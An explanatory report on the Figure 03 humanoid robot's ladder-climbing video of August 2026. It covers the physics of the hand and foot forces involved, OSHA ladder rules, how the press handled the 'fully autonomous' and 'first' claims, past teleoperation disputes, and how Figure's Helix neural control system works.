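# Figure 03's ladder climb of August 2026: the video, the robot's control system, the "first humanoid" claim and the production figures

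## Figure 03 and what climbing a ladder demands of a robot

The Californian company Figure introduced Figure 03, a humanoid robot with two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions, in October 2025. In early August 2026 Brett Adcock, the company's founder and chief executive, posted a video of a Figure 03 climbing a short ladder and called the climb fully autonomous. The claims that no humanoid had climbed a ladder unaided before and that Figure now builds one robot per hour also affect how to interpret the video. Roboticists have tried to get humanoids up ladders since at least 2008, partly because power plants and shipyards have many ladders, and partly because mistakes that matter little on a floor can make a robot fall off a ladder.

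### The company and the robot

Adcock founded Figure in 2022, after co-founding an online recruitment marketplace and the air-taxi maker Archer Aviation. The company is based in San Jose and builds robots for warehouses, factories and homes at its own factory, BotQ. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock from December 2026, still lists Figure 03 as the current model. The robot runs Helix, Figure's family of neural networks that turn camera images, touch and body sensing into movement.

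Published heights for the robot differ. Figure's specification page lists 5 feet 8 inches (173 cm) and 61 kg, with a payload of 20 kg, a speed of 1.2 m/s and five hours of running time. At the launch, The Decoder's *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes, clean floors* gave 168 cm and 60 kg. Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies for investors, had listed the same height and weight for Figure 01, Figure's first robot, and the payload, speed and running time match too. The launch coverage probably repeated an old data sheet, so Figure's current page is the better guide.

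The cameras and hands matter most for climbing. According to Figure's launch text, the new main cameras, in the head, have twice the frame rate of the old ones, a quarter of the delay and a 60% wider field of view each. A wide-angle camera in each palm keeps an object in sight when something blocks the main cameras, such as when the robot reaches into a cabinet. The fingertips are soft, and each has a touch sensor that can detect a weight as small as three grams, roughly that of a paperclip. The launch text mentions the feet only because they contain the wireless charging coils. It does not mention ladders, though Figure's product page advertises stairs.

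All of these are the maker's own statements. The Decoder noted at the launch that every demonstration had come from the maker, and Modern Robotics wrote 14 months later that nobody had independently tested the company's home demonstrations.

### The vocabulary of robot control

A robot acts *autonomously* when no person steers it during the task, however much its engineers prepared it beforehand. A robot that has practised on one ladder for weeks, and would fall off any other, still climbs that ladder autonomously. In *teleoperation*, a person controls the robot's movements from a distance. When Adcock said of the Figure 03 launch film that "nothing in this film is teleoperated", as The Decoder reported, he ruled out only a remote operator.

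One demonstration can combine autonomous control with remote control by a person. *LadderMan* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.3 m tall, climb a ladder autonomously. At the top, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset takes over the arms to change a light bulb or straighten a painting.

A *policy* is the trained function that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. The G1's climbing policy takes three inputs: images from a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view; a command to climb up or down; and *proprioception*, the robot's sensing of its own joint positions, motion and orientation. The policy outputs a target position for each joint and revises these targets continually as the robot moves.

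Engineers can produce such a policy by *reinforcement learning*, in which the robot tries actions and those that earn reward become more likely. On a ladder, the reward might rise as a hand gets closer to the right spot on the next rung. Early attempts mostly end in falls, so the training usually takes place in a physics simulator. Moving the policy to a physical robot is called *sim-to-real transfer*, and it is *zero-shot* if the policy gets no further training on the real robot. Outside research papers, "zero-shot" can have a looser meaning. In November 2026 Adcock applied it to a clip in which a Figure 03 found an apple again after a person had moved the table, apparently meaning that the robot had not practised that situation.

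The older alternative is *model-based control*, which computes movements from explicit equations and a model of the robot and its surroundings. Vaillant, Kheddar and colleagues used it in *Vertical Ladder Climbing by the HRP-2 Humanoid Robot* (2014). Their software had the ladder's dimensions in advance and planned the sequence of holds before the robot moved.

### Why a ladder is harder than stairs

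On a staircase, each foot lands on a broad tread, the legs carry all the weight, and a hand on the banister is optional. A ladder has narrow rungs instead of treads. A person or robot standing on a floor corrects small losses of balance by pressing harder with the toes or heel, which moves the point where the ground pushes back. For a 61 kg robot, moving that point by 10 cm produces a righting torque of about 60 newton-metres. The rungs that HRP-2 climbed were 17 mm thick. On a rung that size, the point of support can move less than a centimetre either way from the middle, which limits the same robot to about 5 newton-metres. The foot can also tip around the rung. The ankles, which do much of the balancing on flat ground, can therefore correct very little on a ladder, and the hands must take over.

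The supports are also separated by gaps. A walker who stumbles can put a foot down almost anywhere, but a climber's feet and hands can go only on the rungs.

In *four-beat* climbing, the climber moves one limb at a time and keeps the other three on the ladder. In *two-beat* climbing, a hand and a foot move together, so the climber cannot keep three points of control, as *Ladder Safety* points out. *Development of Design Interventions for Preventing Falls from Fixed Ladders* (Armstrong, Ashton-Miller and colleagues, 2008) cites earlier measurements in which people had three limbs in contact for only 37% of the time on a ladder at 60 degrees and 52% on a vertical one. The paper's own twelve volunteers, though, never lifted a foot unless both hands were on the ladder. A robot that moves one limb at a time climbs more slowly, but if one hold fails, it still has two others.

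Each hold is also the base for the next reach, so errors add up. If a robot's estimate of its own lean is off by one degree, a hand 1.2 m above its feet will be about 2 cm from its calculated position, which is more than the thickness of the rungs HRP-2 climbed. Vaillant and colleagues saw a similar problem with HRP-2. Its closed gripper left a large gap around the rung, the rung could shift inside it, and the robot's posture drifted from the planned one. The drift mattered more because the points of contact on a ladder lie in one plane and are, as they observed, "nearly aligned", so they don't resist tipping in every direction as widely spread supports do.

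The robot also has to see the rungs. Depth cameras lose pixels and add noise, and while a few bad pixels make no difference on a wide tread, they may be most of what the camera captures of a rung. Many walking robots convert their sensor readings into an elevation map, a grid of ground heights, but Zhao and colleagues note that anything as thin and sparse as a ladder is hard to capture in such maps. The gaps between rungs also cause trouble, because the camera picks up any clutter behind them. Figure 03's palm cameras could plausibly help in the last few centimetres of a reach, when the robot's forearm may hide the rung from its head cameras, but they can't help it place its feet.

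People can't see their feet well while climbing a ladder, so they feel for the rungs. The force recordings of Armstrong and colleagues show a short plateau before the main load. Climbers rested the foot lightly on the rung, apparently to confirm that it was there, and then put their weight on it. A robot could do the same if it can sense contact at the foot.

### The pull on the hands

How hard the hands must hold follows from a short calculation. Picture a robot standing still on a vertical ladder. Its body cannot pass through the rungs, so its centre of mass, the point at which its weight effectively acts, hangs some distance *d* out from them. The weight *W* therefore tends to tip the robot backwards around its feet, with a torque of *W* × *d*. The hands, at a height *h* above the feet, resist by pulling towards the ladder with a force *F*, which supplies a torque of *F* × *h*. The robot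 stays put when the two are equal:

*F* = *W* × *d* / *h*

Figure 03 has a mass of 61 kg, so it weighs about 598 newtons (N); 10 N is roughly the weight of one kilogram. Figure has not published the other two quantities, but plausible values are 0.3 m for the distance from the rungs out to the centre of mass and 1.2 m for the height of the hands above the feet. The pull is then 598 × 0.3 / 1.2, or about 150 N, a quarter of the robot's weight. Both hands can share the pull while they hold on, but when one lets go to reach for the next rung, the other has to bear all 150 N.

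That is the force needed to hold up 15 kg. The robot's rated payload is 20 kg, which is only mildly reassuring because Figure does not state whether that rating is for one hand or two. The force is also about five thousand times the smallest that the fingertip sensors can register. Figure built the fingertips for delicate objects and has given a lower limit for the sensors, but its launch text gives no upper limit.

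The pull is sensitive to posture. It drops to 100 N if the robot hugs the ladder, with its centre of mass 0.2 m out, and rises to 200 N at 0.4 m. Holding on lower down, with the hands only 0.9 m above the feet, also raises the original 150 N to 200 N. A full 20 kg payload in a backpack, half a metre from the rungs, would add about 80 N.

Holding on with one hand creates a second difficulty, because that hand is off to one side. In *An Ergonomic Analysis of the Ladder Climbing Activity* (Bloswick and Chaffin, 1990), volunteers preferred to keep their hands about 32 cm apart. At that spacing, a one-handed pull of 150 N acts 16 cm from the body's midline. This produces a torque of about 24 newton-metres, which tends to swing the body round like a door and which the feet have to counter.

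Measurements on people suggest that the calculation is about right or, if anything, low. Bloswick and Chaffin had ten men climb a ladder with force sensors in its rungs. On the vertical ladder, the force on the hand peaked at nearly 30% of body weight, when one hand and one foot were holding. Armstrong and colleagues recorded average peaks of 28% to 39% at the hand and 94% to 100% at the foot. For a robot of Figure 03's weight, the hand peaks would be about 170 to 230 N. As expected, real peaks exceed the figure for a robot standing still, because a moving climber also has to accelerate its body and people lift a little with their arms. In both cases, the legs raise the body and the hands stop it from falling backwards.

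A robot needs less pull to stand still on a leaning ladder, because the upper rungs lie further forward than the lower ones and leave room for the body above the feet. Suppose the same robot's centre of mass is still 0.3 m horizontally from the ladder and is 0.9 m above the feet. At 80 degrees from the ground, the ladder is 16 cm further forward at that height than at the feet. The centre of mass is then only 14 cm behind the feet, and the pull falls to about 70 N. At roughly 72 degrees, the centre of mass is directly over the feet and no pull is needed. On a shallower ladder, the robot can rest some of its weight forward against the ladder.

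Bloswick and Chaffin saw this shift in load from the hands to the feet when they tilted their volunteers' ladder in steps from vertical to 20 degrees off vertical (70 degrees from the ground). The average effort at the elbow fell from 33% of the men's maximum strength to 4%, while the effort at the ankle rose from 30% to nearly 50%.

A robot with weak hands can climb a leaning ladder, although hands still help steady the body when a foot moves or slips. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, an American government contest for disaster-response robots, the winning machine climbed a 60-degree ladder with rungs 10 cm deep without using its arms. Vaillant and colleagues write that this ladder "more closely resembles stairs". Zhao and colleagues, whose robot climbed at angles of 65 to 69 degrees, say their system cannot yet climb vertical ladders, partly because these involve larger contact forces and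 tighter margins of stability. A robot's success on a leaning ladder is therefore weak evidence that it could climb a vertical one.

### Friction and grip

If the hands pull the robot towards the ladder with 150 N, the feet must press forward against the rung with the same force to keep the robot from accelerating into the rungs. The feet also press down with about 598 N, so the ratio of forward to downward force is 0.25.

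Whether the foot slips depends on the coefficient of friction, which is the largest sideways force a contact can resist divided by the force pressing the surfaces together. In the example, a level sole on top of the rung needs a coefficient of at least 0.25 to stay in place. Bloswick and Chaffin measured a ratio of horizontal to vertical force of 0.40 at their climbers' feet and thought a slip was possible on vertical ladders.

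The angle of the foot also affects how much friction a climber needs. A shoe on a floor can slide only along the floor, but on a narrow rung the direction in which it can slide depends on the tilt of the sole. *Foot-body coupling angle is a strong kinematic predictor of friction requirements* (Griffin, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports on 21 people filmed descending a ladder with a force plate under one rung. They needed a friction coefficient of 0.25 on average, and generally more with the ladder at 90 degrees than at 75. Raising the toes by 10 degrees lowered the requirement by 0.135, more than half of that average. In earlier studies of people going up, however, less friction was needed when the toes pointed down. A robot that climbs both ways may therefore need to place its feet differently going up and coming down.

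*Kinematics and kinetics of the shoe during unexpected ladder slip events* reports experiments in which the rung met the shoe near the ball of the foot, and the shoe then slid forward by 28 mm on average, at a peak speed of 0.34 m/s. At that speed, the slide takes around a tenth of a second. To catch the slip, a control system must detect it and tighten the hands within that time.

A hand grips a rung differently from a side rail. Fingers can hook over a horizontal rung, so the bones, or a robot's metal links, take much of the load. On a vertical rail, only the friction from squeezing stops the hand from sliding down. Armstrong and colleagues found that some strong people could hang their full weight from one hand on a fixed steel rung 1 inch thick, but few if any could do so on a vertical rod or bar. When HRP-2 climbed, the pull acted on weak points of its grippers and in some cases forced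 them open. Stronger motor settings kept the grippers shut on the rungs but not on the rails, so the researchers left the rails out of the autonomous climb.

### The ladders that workplace rules allow

Regulations limit how much ladders vary. In the United States, two Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules, OSHA's *Ladders* (2018) for general industry and OSHA's *Ladders* for construction, require rungs to be parallel, level and evenly spaced, between 10 and 14 inches (25 to 36 cm) apart from centre to centre. Exceptions include ladders in elevator shafts and on telecommunication towers, and stepstools, whose steps may be as little as 8 inches (20 cm) apart. Even spacing helps a robot because once it has located two rungs, it can predict where the rest are.

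The permitted angle depends on the type of ladder. A fixed ladder, permanently attached to a building or structure, may be vertical but may not overhang. For a portable ladder that leans on a wall, the construction rule places the foot about one quarter of the ladder's working length from the wall, which gives an angle of 75.5 degrees. Mobile ladder stands, the wheeled steps common in warehouses, may slope at no more than 60 degrees, and their steps must be at least 7 inches (18 cm) deep.

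The table lists these limits alongside the ladders from the two robot experiments already mentioned. The last column repeats the earlier calculation for Figure 03 at each angle, assuming the same posture, so its values are estimates rather than measurements.

| Ladder | Angle from the ground | Spacing | Depth of rung or step | Hand pull for Figure 03, standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ladder, OSHA | up to 90° | 25–36 cm | no figure set | 150 N when vertical |
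| Leaning portable ladder, OSHA | about 75.5° | 25–36 cm | no figure set | about 35 N |
| Mobile ladder stand, OSHA | up to 60° | up to 25 cm | at least 18 cm | none |
| HRP-2's ladder, Vaillant and colleagues | 90° | 30 cm | 1.7 cm | 150 N |
| G1's ladder A, Zhao and colleagues | 65.5° | 24.8 cm | 8 cm | none |
| G1's ladder B, Zhao and colleagues | 69.2° | 23.1 cm | 8 cm | none |
| G1's ladder C, Zhao and colleagues | 64.8° | 25.5 cm | 20 cm | none |

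The angle column matters most for the load on the hands. In Bloswick and Chaffin's experiment, the ladder's slant explained 47% of the variation in hand force, while rung spacing, climbing speed and direction each explained about 1% or less. Rung spacing still matters for reach. HRP-2 could climb no more than two rungs of its ladder because its arms could not reach the next hold.

Width can also be a constraint. OSHA requires at least 11.5 inches (29 cm) of clear width on portable ladders and 16 inches (41 cm) on fixed ones. HRP-2's ladder had 29 cm between the rails, and the robot could not fit both feet on one rung. Fixed ladders need only 7 inches (18 cm) of free space behind the rungs, which limits how far a large foot can go through. OSHA also requires climbers to face the ladder, grasp it with at least one hand and carry nothing that could upset their balance. The winning robot in the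 DARPA contest climbed hands-free, which would not have met the grasping requirement.

In *Straight ladder inclined angle in a field environment*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured 265 portable ladders that professional cable-television installers had set up at work. The average angle was 67.3 degrees, about eight degrees shallower than the recommended 75.5, even though all 67 installers had received training. A ladder that shallow is more likely to slide at its base, but climbing it takes less force from the hands. By the calculation above, Figure 03 would need no force from its hands while standing still on it.

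## The video and what was said about it

Brett Adcock posted the ladder video on X, reportedly on 1 August 2026, with the words "F.03 can now climb a ladder, fully autonomous". The wording comes from *Figure 03 demonstrates autonomous ladder climbing in video*, a report on Humanoid.guide, a website that covers the humanoid robot industry. With "can now", Adcock presents a single climb as an ongoing ability, and he does not specify which ladders the robot can climb. He does not claim in this sentence that the climb was a first.

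### What the footage shows

Published descriptions of the footage are brief. TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026) describes the robot gripping and climbing a "short ladder" slowly and under control. Humanoid.guide adds that no person visibly helps it. Geekweek's *Przełom w robotyce. Robot humanoidalny wspina się po drabinie*, a Polish report that appeared by 4 August, includes a still of a black Figure 03 standing in front of a metal structure that resembles an industrial ladder, so the robot seems to have started from the floor. Its writer, Dawid Długosz, thought the robot climbed quite gracefully.

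These reports do not give the number of rungs, the angle of the ladder or the duration of the climb. They also do not state whether the robot reached the top or came back down, whether it wore a safety line, or whether anyone stood close enough to catch it.

The number of rungs matters because the start of a climb is easier than the rest. While one foot is still on the floor, the robot has much better support than any rung provides. It depends entirely on the ladder once both feet have left the floor, and small errors of position add up only after several more rungs. At the rung spacing that American workplace rules allow, a robot standing on the third rung is only about 75 cm to 1.1 m up.

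The angle could change the task even more, because a robot standing still has to pull steadily with its hands on a vertical ladder but not on a shallow one. A safety line could also matter if it were taut, because it would then carry part of the robot's weight, while a slack line would only catch a fall. Humanoid.guide's observation that no person visibly helps does not rule out either kind of line.

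### How the story grew

The technology site Interesting Engineering reported the post early on, and Humanoid.guide based its own article on that report. Geekweek had covered the post by 4 August. TechRepublic's article, dated 10 August, first ran on its sister site eWeek. The reports broadly agree, but this is weak confirmation because they all draw on Adcock's post and a production update that Figure published in April. TechRepublic and Humanoid.guide quote nobody who watched the climb in person, and Humanoid.guide notes that nobody had independently verified it.

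Descriptions of the terrain Figure's control system could handle included ladders by August, but not in April. Figure's April update described a new version of System 0, the part of Helix that handles balance and movement, which could now use the head cameras. The company showed the robot on stairs and also named ramps and uneven terrain. The update mentions ladders only in the phrase "fallback ladders", a term for software that lets a robot carry on at reduced performance after a fault. Abdullahi (2026), in *Figure's Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone*, covered the update for eWeek on 30 April and also wrote of stairs and uneven surfaces. In August, the same reporter's article on the ladder video said Figure claimed that the system helped robots on "stairs, ladders, and uneven ground". Humanoid.guide has a similar list and attributes it to Interesting Engineering.

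Figure may have made the broader claim elsewhere. It wrote in April that stairs were only the first use of a general underlying ability. But a reader of the August coverage could easily conclude that Figure had documented ladder climbing in the spring, when it had documented stairs.

The reports also differ on the software. TechRepublic and Geekweek write that the robot used Helix, and TechRepublic attributes this to Figure. Humanoid.guide writes that Figure has not disclosed the "control stack", the programs that ran the robot in the clip. Both can be true if Figure named Helix but did not specify which version or which parts of it controlled the climb.

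Second-hand accounts also say that the robot climbed with no teleoperation and no pre-mapped path. Adcock's sentence contains neither phrase. The nearest match in the coverage is TechRepublic's statement, attributed to Figure, that the robot did not rely on "remote control or a scripted sequence". "Fully autonomous" ordinarily means there was no teleoperation, but it does not rule out a pre-mapped path. Climbing without one would be the more impressive achievement, because the robot would have had to find the rungs itself, whereas HRP-2 had the dimensions of its ladder in advance.

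The word "first" appears to come from the press. Geekweek's summary of its article calls Figure 03 the first humanoid to get up a ladder without human help, and Długosz's opening says the robot did something for the first time in the history of robotics. According to Długosz, Figure itself boasted only of another milestone. TechRepublic and Humanoid.guide do not call the climb a first. The claim warranted caution because the University of Illinois project page *DRC-Hubo*, from the time of the DARPA Robotics Challenge more than ten years earlier, has a caption that reads "Autonomous ladder climbing".

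### What "fully autonomous" can mean

Adcock's phrase means at least that no person steered the robot's limbs during the climb. It is less clear whether the phrase also rules out other kinds of help.

An operator can help a robot without steering it. Figure acknowledged in April that stairs and ramps had until then required "hand-tuned mode switches and operator intervention", meaning that engineers had prepared separate settings for different terrain and a person sometimes had to step in. A robot that climbs by itself after someone has switched it into a ladder mode is autonomous in a weaker sense than one that recognises the ladder and adapts. Figure used the stricter sense in January 2026, when *Introducing Helix 02* described a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes "with no resets and no human intervention". The ladder post includes no such statement.

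A robot that replays a recorded sequence of movements needs no operator either. Replay alone would be unreliable on a ladder, because even a slight unplanned lean can make a hand miss its rung. But engineers could add automatic balance corrections to a fixed sequence and start the robot from a marked spot on the floor. That might work well on one ladder, and a viewer would struggle to tell it from a climb guided by cameras. TechRepublic reported that the climb was unscripted, which would rule this out, but the report relies on Figure's word.

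Adcock did not claim in August that the ladder was new to the robot. He called the ladder clip "fully autonomous", whereas he had called November's apple clip "zero shot and fully autonomous", though the difference may just be due to a hurried caption. Figure had been more explicit about stairs, writing in April that the robot needed "no real-world fine-tuning" for them.

The phrase also leaves open who decided the robot should climb. Presumably a person told it to, as people told the robot in the apple clip to fetch the apple. Most people would still call the climb autonomous, just as they would say that a worker told to climb a ladder did so unaided.

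### What Figure has not published

TechRepublic and Humanoid.guide listed details that Figure had not disclosed. The table gives the main ones and several other conditions that the coverage does not specify.

| Not published | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts and success rate | The clip could show a typical climb or the best of many |
| The ladder's angle, rung spacing and rung depth | These largely determine how hard the hands must hold and where the feet can go |
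| Earlier training on this ladder or a copy of it | A robot trained on one ladder may fail on another |
| Safety line, padding or helpers off camera | A taut line would make the climb easier, and any protection would make a fall less costly |
| Commands given during the climb | An operator might have started, stopped or switched the robot's behaviour |
| Where the computing ran | A robot that depends on an outside computer can fail when it loses the connection |
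| Behaviour after a slip | Recovery is harder to show than a clean climb |
| Performance with a load or in bad weather | Maintenance workers often carry tools and work outdoors |

The robot probably ran its neural networks entirely on board during the ladder climb, as Adcock has said of other demonstrations, but he has not confirmed this for the clip. According to TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, Adcock said in February 2026 that two graphics processors in the robot's torso did all the neural network computing, at about 200 cycles per second and with no external network. In May, he said that robots sorting packages ran Helix 02 entirely on board. On-board computing is especially likely for the climb because a delayed balance correction could cause a fall.

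Coverage up to early December 2026 adds no new information about the ladder climb. Modern Robotics' profile of Adcock that month reviewed Figure's autumn demonstrations but gave no ladder results. Figure has released only a successful ladder climb, although it has published results that include failures for household tasks. According to the company's own results, reported in September, a newer version of its software, Helix 2.5, completed 237 of 420 household trials (about 56%) in 30 homes where it had not trained.

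### Earlier disputes over Figure's demonstrations

Critics had questioned Figure's public claims well before the ladder video. In an April 2025 *Fortune* article, *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, Del Rey (2025) asked whether Adcock was exaggerating the company's work at a BMW plant in South Carolina by making a small feasibility trial sound like a large deployment. According to PrometheusRoot, an unsigned online profile and so a weak source, Adcock responded by threatening legal action.

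New Market Pitch's *How's Figure AI doing these days?* reports that Figure responded in November 2025 with a fuller account of the BMW work. The account gave a target of 84 seconds for the whole work cycle, including 37 seconds for loading, and figures of over 99% successful placements and zero human resets per shift. A customer could check these numbers against its own records, which is not possible with a short video.

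Longport, an investment platform, reported that Figure had released a longer video in June 2025, showing 60 unedited minutes of a robot sorting packages. According to the report, Figure said the average handling time had fallen from 5.0 to 4.05 seconds. An hour without cuts makes it hard to hide failed attempts, but it does not rule out a remote operator.

The most persistent complaint has been the suspicion that a hidden operator controls the robots. PrometheusRoot mentions critics who accused Figure of "puppeteering" after footage of its robot on the *Shawn Ryan Show*, an American interview programme. The suspicion returned on a larger scale in May 2026. RoboHorizon's *Figure CEO Claims 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts, Vows Livestream to Prove It* (2026) reports that Scott Walter, a robotics veteran, challenged companies to prove that a humanoid could work an eight-hour shift autonomously. Adcock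 replied that Figure's robots did this every day and, when pressed for proof, promised a livestream for the next day.

Three robots took turns sorting packages on a conveyor belt at Figure's headquarters. TechRadar described the task as finding the barcode, picking up the package and sending it on with the barcode facing down. Some viewers noticed hand gestures that looked like those of a human operator. In Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids' viral trial run* (2026), Adcock denied any teleoperation and said the robot lifted its left hand out of the way every time it turned left for packages.

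This was a better answer than a flat denial because viewers could check it against many hours of footage. A gesture that recurs at the same point in every turn is consistent with a trained policy but does not prove there was one, since a person doing a repetitive job also develops habits. A humanlike gesture does not prove that a person was in control either, because a policy trained on recordings of people can reproduce their mannerisms.

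The livestream also showed how much Adcock's claims can depend on definitions. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that Adcock announced more than 30,000 packages with "zero failures" after about a day. He later told Bloomberg that the total was close to 60,000 in around 50 hours, or about three seconds per package, which matches the speed he gave separately. "Zero failures" probably meant that no robot broke down or needed rescue. It cannot have meant that every package left the robot the right way up, because Adcock also told Bloomberg that Figure was still aiming for a 90% success rate in turning packages for barcode scanning.

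### The scrutiny of autumn 2026

In October, Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival humanoid called Optimus, extended the criticism to nearly all complex robot demonstrations. The Chinese news item *马斯克称演示机器人是预编排不是真AI* (中国蓝新闻, 2026) reported that he told an audience at Tesla's Texas factory that such demonstrations were choreographed in advance and used remote control on site. Musk argued that a robot with real AI must cope with situations it has not seen before. He has a commercial interest in casting doubt on competitors, but the ladder post leaves the distinction he draws unresolved.

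Musk returned to the subject at a summit on 18 November, saying that if someone moved a table with an apple on it, the robot might no longer find the apple. *Figure AI*, Müller's article for the German edition of Notebookcheck, reports that Adcock took the example literally. In a 41-second clip posted on 23 November, a Figure 03 picks up an apple from a table on request and puts it back. Staff move the table, and the robot walks to the table's new position and picks up the apple again.

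The clip fairly answers part of the criticism, because a robot that had merely memorised the apple's coordinates would have reached into empty air. It does not rule out remote control, since a hidden operator would easily find the moved table. 快科技's *马斯克质疑机器人全靠摆拍！对手不服气* (2026), a Chinese technology report, concluded that 41 seconds could not show that the robot would cope with every unfamiliar setting or independently verify its autonomy. The August coverage does not describe even a comparable change to the ladder's setting, such as moving the ladder between two climbs.

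Adcock's forecasts also drew criticism that autumn. Modern Robotics cites an October *Forbes* profile, which argued that there was a wide gap between what Figure's robots could do and what Adcock promised they would do next. In an interview published on 16 November, Adcock said he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, but he would not promise it.

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it had dismissed him for warning executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed him for poor performance and would discredit his allegations in court. By early December 2026, the lawsuit was unresolved and had not gone to trial.

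## How Figure says Helix controls the robot

Figure has not explained how it controlled the ladder climb, but in January and April 2026 it described the software its robots normally run. Those descriptions show which parts of a climb the system could already handle and which would have needed something new.

Helix 02, the current version in August, was released on 27 January, according to Ngo (2026) in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*. It has three layers, each running faster than the one above, though Figure calls it "a single neural system". System 2 sets goals, System 1 turns them into target positions for the joints, and System 0 drives the motors.

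Figure splits the work this way because a network large enough to interpret both a room and an instruction needs about a tenth of a second for each output, which is too slow when the robot is losing its balance. A small network can respond within a millisecond but cannot interpret an instruction.

| Layer | Outputs per second | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Not published for Helix 02; 7 to 9 in the original Helix | Camera images, the robot's state, instructions in ordinary language | A set of numbers that encodes the current goal |
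| System 1 | 200 | The goal, head and palm cameras, fingertip touch, proprioception | Target positions for all joints, including the fingers |
| System 0 | 1,000 | System 1's targets, joint state, motion of the body; since April, a 3D representation from the head cameras | Motor commands for the joints |

### Goals and joint targets

The best guide to System 2 is the original Helix of early 2025, which controlled only the upper body. According to Figure's *Helix*, System 2 was a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the internet, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a Chinese report on the later Helix 02, confirms that this version also started from a ready-made vision-language model.

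The two upper layers run without waiting for each other. In the original Helix, System 2 repeatedly wrote its latest goal to shared memory, and System 1 used the most recent one. That goal was always a fraction of a second old, so Figure's engineers built the same delay into the training. On a ladder, an old goal would do little harm, because the goal "climb the ladder" stays the same from the bottom rung to the top. Figure also writes that System 2 does not need to plan footsteps or coordinate the arms and legs, so a lower layer would choose the next rung.

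The original System 1 had 80 million parameters. Figure trained it on about 500 hours of people teleoperating robots, adjusting the network until its outputs came close to what the operators had done in the same situations. Helix 02 extended System 1 to the legs and connected it to the palm cameras and fingertip sensors, which the robot would need to find and grip a rung.

A week after the original announcement, Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* described a network trained to estimate the position and orientation of the robot's hands from its camera images. Figure built it so that one policy could run on several robots with slightly different hardware. On a ladder, the same ability could correct for a misjudged lean, because the robot can measure the distance between hand and rung directly when both are in view. Figure has not said whether Helix 02 kept this feature.

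According to the same update, System 1 produced its actions in "chunks", short sequences computed in advance, so it did not necessarily use new images for each of its 200 targets per second. For example, it might compute 20 targets from one set of images and issue them over a tenth of a second. If the ladder shifted during that time, any correction would have to come from the next chunk or from System 0.

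### Balance and motor control

System 0 was new in Helix 02. It has 10 million parameters; the original System 2 had 700 times as many. If System 0 uses each parameter in one multiplication per command, issuing 1,000 commands per second takes ten billion multiplications per second, a modest load for a graphics processor.

Its forerunner was a walking policy for Figure 02, the previous robot. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a single network to control thousands of simulated robots in parallel as they dealt with varied terrain, slips, trips and shoves. Each robot had slightly different physical properties, a method called *domain randomization*. Because the policy has learned to handle thousands of variations, it can also control a real robot, which never exactly matches its simulated model.

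Figure trained System 0 on a wider range of movements. Its engineers converted more than 1,000 hours of human motion data into movements of the robot's joints, since the robot's proportions differ from a person's. They then trained the network to reproduce those movements without falling, so they did not have to design separate rewards for walking, turning, crouching and reaching. The training ran entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 parallel environments. Even at real-time speed, that many environments would together accumulate about 23 years of practice per hour.

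Figure has not published a list of the movements in those 1,000 hours of data. If they include people climbing ladders, System 0 had examples of hand-over-hand climbing to copy from the start. Otherwise, Figure would have had to add them.

System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code, although stairs and ramps still required hand-tuning until April. The line count does not measure how well System 0 works.

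The January account also doesn't explain how the robot would detect a rung underfoot. Figure lists joint state and body motion as System 0's inputs. The fingertip sensors feed System 1, and Figure lists no touch sensor in the foot for either layer. System 0 could still infer contact indirectly, for instance when the leg stops before reaching its target. That may be enough on a floor, but on a ladder the robot also has to detect whether the rung is under the middle of the sole or the tip of the toe, which is harder to tell from joint positions alone.

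Two of Helix 02's published demonstrations come closest to climbing. In the kitchen video from January, the robot closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot while its hands were full, so it could balance on one leg during another task. On 30 June, Figure announced that Figure 03 had arrived at BMW's plant in South Carolina. 凤凰网's *Figure03机器人入驻宝马美国工厂，执行真实物流工作* (2026) reports that Helix 02 lets the robot step and shift its posture while pulling a heavy wheeled cart. Climbing a ladder also requires pulling with the hands while moving the feet, but the robot at BMW was on a floor, and the report gives no figure for the pulling force.

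### How System 0 got its camera input

Until the update of 29 April 2026, System 0 had no information about the ground ahead. The new version passes colour images from the head cameras through a stereo model, which works out distances by comparing two views of the same scene. System 0 receives the resulting 3D representation of the robot's surroundings alongside proprioception and can adjust a step before the foot lands.

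Stereo vision rests on a simple relation. A point at distance *Z* appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the shift *s* between them is larger for nearby points:

*Z* = *f* × *B* / *s*

Here *B* is the distance between the cameras and *f* is their focal length, measured in pixels like the shift. Figure has not published either value, but 6 cm and 600 pixels are plausible. With those values, a rung half a metre from the robot's head would shift by 72 pixels, and a one-pixel error would change its estimated distance by about 7 mm. A rung at the robot's feet, 1.6 m below the cameras, would shift by only 22.5 pixels, and the same error would change its estimated distance by about 7 cm. Because the robot looks almost straight down at that rung, nearly all of the error would be in the rung's height. Good stereo models make errors of well under a pixel, which would reduce both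 distance errors, but the error for the feet would still be about ten times the error for the hands.

Rungs pose another problem for stereo vision. If the cameras sit side by side, as in most stereo systems, the stereo model measures how far an object shifts sideways between the two images. This shift is hard to measure for a plain horizontal bar because the bar looks the same all along its length. The ends of the rung, where it meets the side rails, provide better clues, as do scratches and dirt. The edge of a stair poses the same problem, but a stair also has a broad tread with its own texture.

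The robot could avoid part of this difficulty by using earlier camera views, because each rung under its feet was level with its head a little earlier in the climb, when the cameras could see it much better. Figure does not state whether the 3D representation keeps earlier views or what form it takes. A full three-dimensional map would suit both stairs and rungs, but an elevation map would suit only stairs.

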